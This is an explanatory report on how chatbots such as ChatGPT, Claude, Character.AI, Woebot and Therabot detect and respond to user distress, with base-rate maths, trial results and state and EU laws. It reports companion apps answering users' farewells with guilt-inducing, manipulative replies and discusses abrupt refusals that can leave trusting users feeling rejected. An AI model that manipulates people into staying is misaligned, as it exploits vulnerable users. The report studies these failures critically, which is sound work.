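When a conversation exceeds what the model can process, ChatGPT drops part of it and keeps the newest and most relevant messages. If someone mentions an assault early in a long conversation and ChatGPT drops that message, the model could later write a similar scene with no record of the reason to avoid it.

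OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new edition organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It also explains how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what someone wants (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In principle, a model could remember that someone was once attacked by a dog and leave dogs out of a story for them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new edition similar in practice to the previous one, but OpenAI may still have dropped the ban on quitting.

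### Alerting another person

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message does not quote the conversation, to protect the user's privacy.

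Among ChatGPT's safeguards, this comes closest to a therapist's follow-up call, but users have to set it up before they need it. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that NPR's reporter had trouble locating the feature and warns that a person in crisis might struggle with the setup. The feature also covers only self-harm, so a user who had a flashback during a story and then stopped typing would probably not trigger an alert.

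OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared replies in 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. The clinicians often differed over what a good reply looks like, agreeing with one another only 71–77% of the time across the topics they rated.

In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, published on an app company's website, Moen (2026) collects several independent tests that found serious failures. In one test, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. In another, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. These tests cover different products and often older models, so they do not give a current failure rate for ChatGPT.

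Most tests also concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI has acknowledged this gap and worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to develop MentalHealthBench, which covers a wider range of conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests are more relevant to generated stories, which may become upsetting only gradually.

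### Claude and Character.AI

Anthropic also checks conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for suicide risk. In December 2025 it described a classifier that can trigger a banner offering local helplines. Anthropic's tests showed why developers should check long conversations as well as single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that clearly indicated a risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56% of the longer ones.

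Some Claude models have been able to end conversations since August 2025. Anthropic intended this for rare cases in which a user is persistently abusive or keeps requesting harmful material. It added the feature mainly because the model's welfare might matter. It told Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat straight away.

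Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often as companions or in stories. In 2024 it began showing a crisis line in response to certain phrases about self-harm, and it later added a notice after an hour of continuous use. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. It announced the change almost four weeks in advance and limited these users to two hours of chat a day in the meantime, planning to lower the limit further before the cut-off.

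This was a much firmer control than a reminder, because a teenager could not dismiss it and carry on. The reduction in hours also gave users some time to adjust. But the company applied the control by age, so it did not distinguish a teenager writing a comic adventure from one reliving abuse through a character.

### Age as a substitute for vulnerability

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but added restrictions. For users it knows are under 18, it tells its model to take extra care with self-harm, graphic content, romantic or sexualised roleplay, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a separate teen version with more protections in August 2026.

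Less than two months later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas and called the teen version an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts to parents had not worked as intended. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report could help outsiders judge the safeguards if it includes failures as well as the number of alerts.

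Even a perfect age check would be a crude guide to dose, because a 40-year-old with PTSD may react much more strongly to a scene than a 16-year-old without it. Teenagers need extra protection, so age limits make sense, but a designer would still need another way to protect vulnerable adults.

### Why most alerts may be false

The newest published figure appears to be OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI compares detecting such conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

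Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of people in crisis (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99%). Out of 100,000 users, 150 are in crisis at OpenAI's estimated rate. The detector catches about 143 of them and misses 7, but it also flags about 999 of the other 99,850 users. Only about one in eight of the 1,142 people it flags is in crisis.

The share of correct alerts depends on the unit the detector judges. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same detector judged each message separately, only about one alert in 22 would be correct.

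A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs before the software raises an alert, but it will then miss more people. The table applies three invented settings to a billion weekly users, 1.5 million of them in crisis:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | People correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | People missed | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1,425,000 | 9,985,000 | 75,000 | 12% |
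| 70% | 99.9% | 1,050,000 | 998,500 | 450,000 | 51% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 750,000 | 99,850 | 750,000 | 88% |

The best setting depends on what happens after an alert. Showing a helpline number does little harm if the alert is wrong, so a company can reasonably use the first setting for that. Telling a user's mother that her son may be suicidal is much more intrusive. OpenAI has people check each case before it notifies a Trusted Contact, but it could not do this for every alert at the first setting. At five minutes each, a week's 11.4 million alerts would need almost 24,000 full-time reviewers. The actual workload is much smaller because Trusted Contact covers only people who enrol.

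The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. A detector with 99% specificity would flag more than 1% of users, so OpenAI must have used a more specific method or corrected for false alarms. The estimate misses people who hide their plans and may count a novelist writing a suicidal character. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

Software that controls the dose of a story would have to detect distress even in people who never mention suicide. Someone whose distress has risen to 80 on the SUDS may write only "ok" or "keep going". Such distress is probably more common than a suicidal crisis, so a smaller share of alarms would be false, but its signs in the text are also weaker. Asking "Do you want to carry on with this scene?" would be simpler than inferring the answer, though it would not help someone too detached to reply thoughtfully.

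### Woebot's trial system and Therabot

Two randomised trials tested chatbots built for mental health support, under much closer supervision than a general product provides. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, compared two versions of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches skills from cognitive behavioural therapy. One version followed fixed rules, while the other used a language model for parts of the conversation. In the second trial, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, which generates its replies freely.

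| | Woebot's trial system | Therabot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 160 adults | 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder |
| Length of treatment | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Comparison | The rule-based version | A waiting list |
| Response to detected risk | Kept the message from the language model and offered helplines | Offered a button for contacting emergency or crisis services |
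| Human checks | Safety monitoring during the trial, and a review of every generated reply afterwards | Staff read replies after Therabot had sent them, and contacted participants when necessary |

In the Woebot trial, software checked every message before the language model received it. If a message expressed clear intent to harm someone or mentioned a recent attempt, the software blocked it and let the user open a fixed list of helplines. Another classifier caught off-topic messages and attempts to change the model's instructions. The software also checked each generated reply for its format and for banned words before the user saw it.

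The developers therefore made the output less variable when a mistake could do the most harm. The study that tested the falling-block game on volunteers likewise used fixed instructions for recalling the film.

After the trial, two people independently checked each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions, but Campellone and colleagues did not grade whether each reply was emotionally suitable. If the replies were independent, finding no failures in 2,207 would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 740. At that rate, with about 27 replies per person, as many as one user in 27 could see a failure in two weeks.

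A reply can follow all four rules and still risk distressing the user. In one such case, a user wrote only that they felt hungover, and the model suggested that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The model had guessed at a happy reason for the drinking, which could have been painful to read for someone who had been drinking to forget an assault.

Campellone and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the software. They excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the previous year. All of the researchers worked for Woebot Health. Their trial ran in October 2023 and used models that are now far out of date, so their checks are a more useful guide for developers than the models' performance.

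The Therabot trial provides better evidence of benefit because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list and measured symptoms. After four weeks, the effect sizes were about 0.85 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety. But staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's unsuitable replies, such as medical advice.

The trial tested the model together with those 28 interventions, so a company that released the same model without people reading the replies would be offering a different treatment. Even with reviewers, a participant could read an upsetting reply before anyone corrected it. Neither trial asked people to relive a trauma, so the results also provide little evidence about whether these controls would be enough for exposure.

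### When a refusal causes harm

A chatbot's sudden refusal may distress someone who has told it about a trauma. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm." They argue that people who confide in a chatbot can come to trust it much as they would a supportive person. If a safety rule then replaces its warm replies with "I can't continue this conversation," the user may feel rejected and ashamed when they most need support, and become less willing to seek help from anyone else.

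Ni and Yang's main example comes from RedNote, a Chinese social media app. A user described receiving complete empathy from a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted a conversation about trauma and self-harm. The user felt isolated and helpless. Ni and Yang compare this with a therapist ending treatment without preparing the patient, which counts as abandonment under professional ethics.

The comparison is plausible but limited. As Ni and Yang acknowledge, a chatbot and its user have no shared treatment goals, informed consent or professional accountability. People who post about a refusal are also likely to be those it upset most. Others may have read the message, rung the helpline and never written about it. Ni and Yang present their account as a hypothesis and have no experiment showing how often this harm occurs.

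Some research suggests that sudden changes to a chatbot can distress its users. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that some users felt their companion had become someone else, and that users who felt this were more likely to mourn. But these users had lost a continuing relationship, which may be much worse than having one request refused.

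### Ni and Yang's alternative

Ni and Yang propose replacing sudden refusals with a gradual transition, which they call the "compassionate completion standard." Before any sensitive topic comes up, the chatbot explains that it has safety rules and may not be able to discuss everything. If it later detects a risk, it slows the conversation and acknowledges how the person feels. It then explains in plain language which limit applies and offers two to four safe choices, such as a calming exercise, drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline.

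The chatbot also explains that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the user did wrong. It helps the user prepare for the chosen step, checks that the plan suits them, and lets them return later.

This approach fits the clinical practice of reducing the dose before ending an exposure. It also limits the harm from false alarms. In the base-rate example, seven of every eight people flagged were not in crisis. A calm question would slightly inconvenience most of them, while ending the conversation could make them feel accused.

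Some details could make matters worse, though. The proposed wording describes a next step as safe "for both of us," as if the chatbot needed protection too, which may strengthen the attachment that made the refusal painful. Telling users that they can return to build on their progress might help someone who has no other support, but it might also encourage users to come back instead of calling a friend. A person in immediate danger should see a crisis number at once, not after several stages.

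### The case for stopping at once

Anthropic's lower scores in longer conversations suggest that a chatbot that keeps talking can keep making mistakes, and a distressed person may be less able to notice a bad reply. If the model is writing an assault scene that has gone wrong, asking it to continue more gently gives it another chance to add something upsetting. An immediate stop is easier to test because a developer can check whether any more of the scene appears.

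A person whose casual story has become frightening also has no therapeutic reason to continue, unlike a patient who has agreed to exposure. The agoraphobia experiments offer some reassurance that leaving at peak fear isn't harmful, but those patients chose to leave and then came back, whereas the software would be deciding for the user when to stop.

Stopping the scene without ending the conversation would resolve much of the disagreement. For example, someone writing a story with a chatbot about a car crash like one they survived might type that they can't breathe and feel as if they are back in the car. The software could immediately stop the story, hide the last passage, and ask in a few plain words whether the person is safe and whether anyone is with them. It would not need to finish the scene gently or close the chat.

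If someone keeps trying to get instructions for self-harm, the chatbot has to firmly refuse that request first, because even a supportive conversation may give them more opportunities to get the instructions. Stopping a scene with a companion character is also difficult because it may mean stepping out of character. Glenthøj's team does this deliberately in avatar therapy when a patient needs comfort, but those patients know that a therapist has been speaking as the avatar all along.

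Experiments provide only indirect evidence. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge different replies to requests that a model might refuse. Participants reacted less negatively when the model gave general information without harmful details than when it simply refused. But the researchers measured opinions of the replies, not later distress or self-harm. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned distressed users to a sudden refusal or a gradual transition and then followed them up.

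Such a trial would be hard to run ethically with people in a suicidal crisis. Researchers could start with milder distress, such as anxiety after a short fictional scene, and compare an abrupt stop with one that includes an explanation and a follow-up question. They would need to contact participants over the next few days, since a polite ending could make people feel better at first without affecting any delayed reaction.

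De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells by users of six popular companion apps and found that more than a third drew a manipulative response, such as an attempt to make the user feel guilty or a hint about something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people stay and send many more messages, often because they were curious or angry. A stop button would therefore be much less useful if the character responded to it in this way.

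### Laws in California and New York

Moen counts two state laws, in California and New York, that require a crisis protocol for AI companions. Both laws address danger based on what the user says and long use based on elapsed time.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

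From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This figure will be hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts were correct, since it could rise because users were in greater danger, the company was missing fewer people at risk, or its detector produced more false alarms. The law does require operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

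New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion services to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Services must also remind users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Adults as well as minors must receive this reminder, but it does not have to suggest a break. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

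### Illinois and the European Union

An Illinois law passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including therapy delivered by AI. These professionals may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make independent treatment decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The law also bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. This could rule out a system that estimated a patient's anxiety from skin conductance and adjusted a virtual scene, even with a therapist in the room. The ban protects patients from inaccurate software, but it may also keep therapists from using a warning system to supplement their own judgement. General chatbots that do not claim to provide therapy may fall outside the law, although people often use them for therapy.

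The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or social or economic circumstances. These rules could cover a companion that deliberately pressured a vulnerable user to stay, but they would be a slow way to address one badly judged scene. Since August 2026, providers must also make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.

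The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Software that analyses only typed text would normally fall outside that definition, so a developer could face different obligations for detecting distress in a voice call than in a text chat. If the developer intends the software to treat an illness, EU medical device law also applies and requires clinical evidence.

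### Time limits and the user's state

The companies and lawmakers have tied their rules to quite different things:

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminder | Elapsed time | A suggestion to take a break |
| Character.AI's one-hour notice | Elapsed time | A notice about time spent |
| California's reminder for known minors | Elapsed time | A suggestion to take a break and a reminder that the chatbot is not human |
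| New York's reminder | Elapsed time | A reminder that the companion is not human |
| California's and New York's crisis rules | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A referral to a crisis service |
| ChatGPT's rerouting | Signs of a sensitive conversation | A different model replies |
| Trusted Contact | Signs of serious self-harm risk, confirmed by a reviewer | A message to someone the user chose |
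| Claude's power to end a chat | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | The conversation closes |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | Age under 18 | No open-ended chat |

A three-hour limit is four times the 45 minutes that many therapists allow for recounting a trauma, and a picture can trigger a flashback in seconds. Because California's reminder depends on time rather than distress, a teenager would get it after three hours of chatting about football but not after 20 minutes in an increasingly violent story. If the story terrified the teenager but they never mentioned suicide or self-harm, the law's crisis referral would not apply either.

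Shortening the limit to 20 minutes would reach that teenager sooner, but it would also interrupt many people who were fine, and they might learn to dismiss the reminder without reading it. A time limit is still a useful backstop because it works even when the software misses every sign of distress. A developer could count only the minutes spent on distressing material and pause the scene after a set amount, whatever the user had typed. The user would then have to choose to continue, and wouldn't need to recognise their own distress and find a way to stop.
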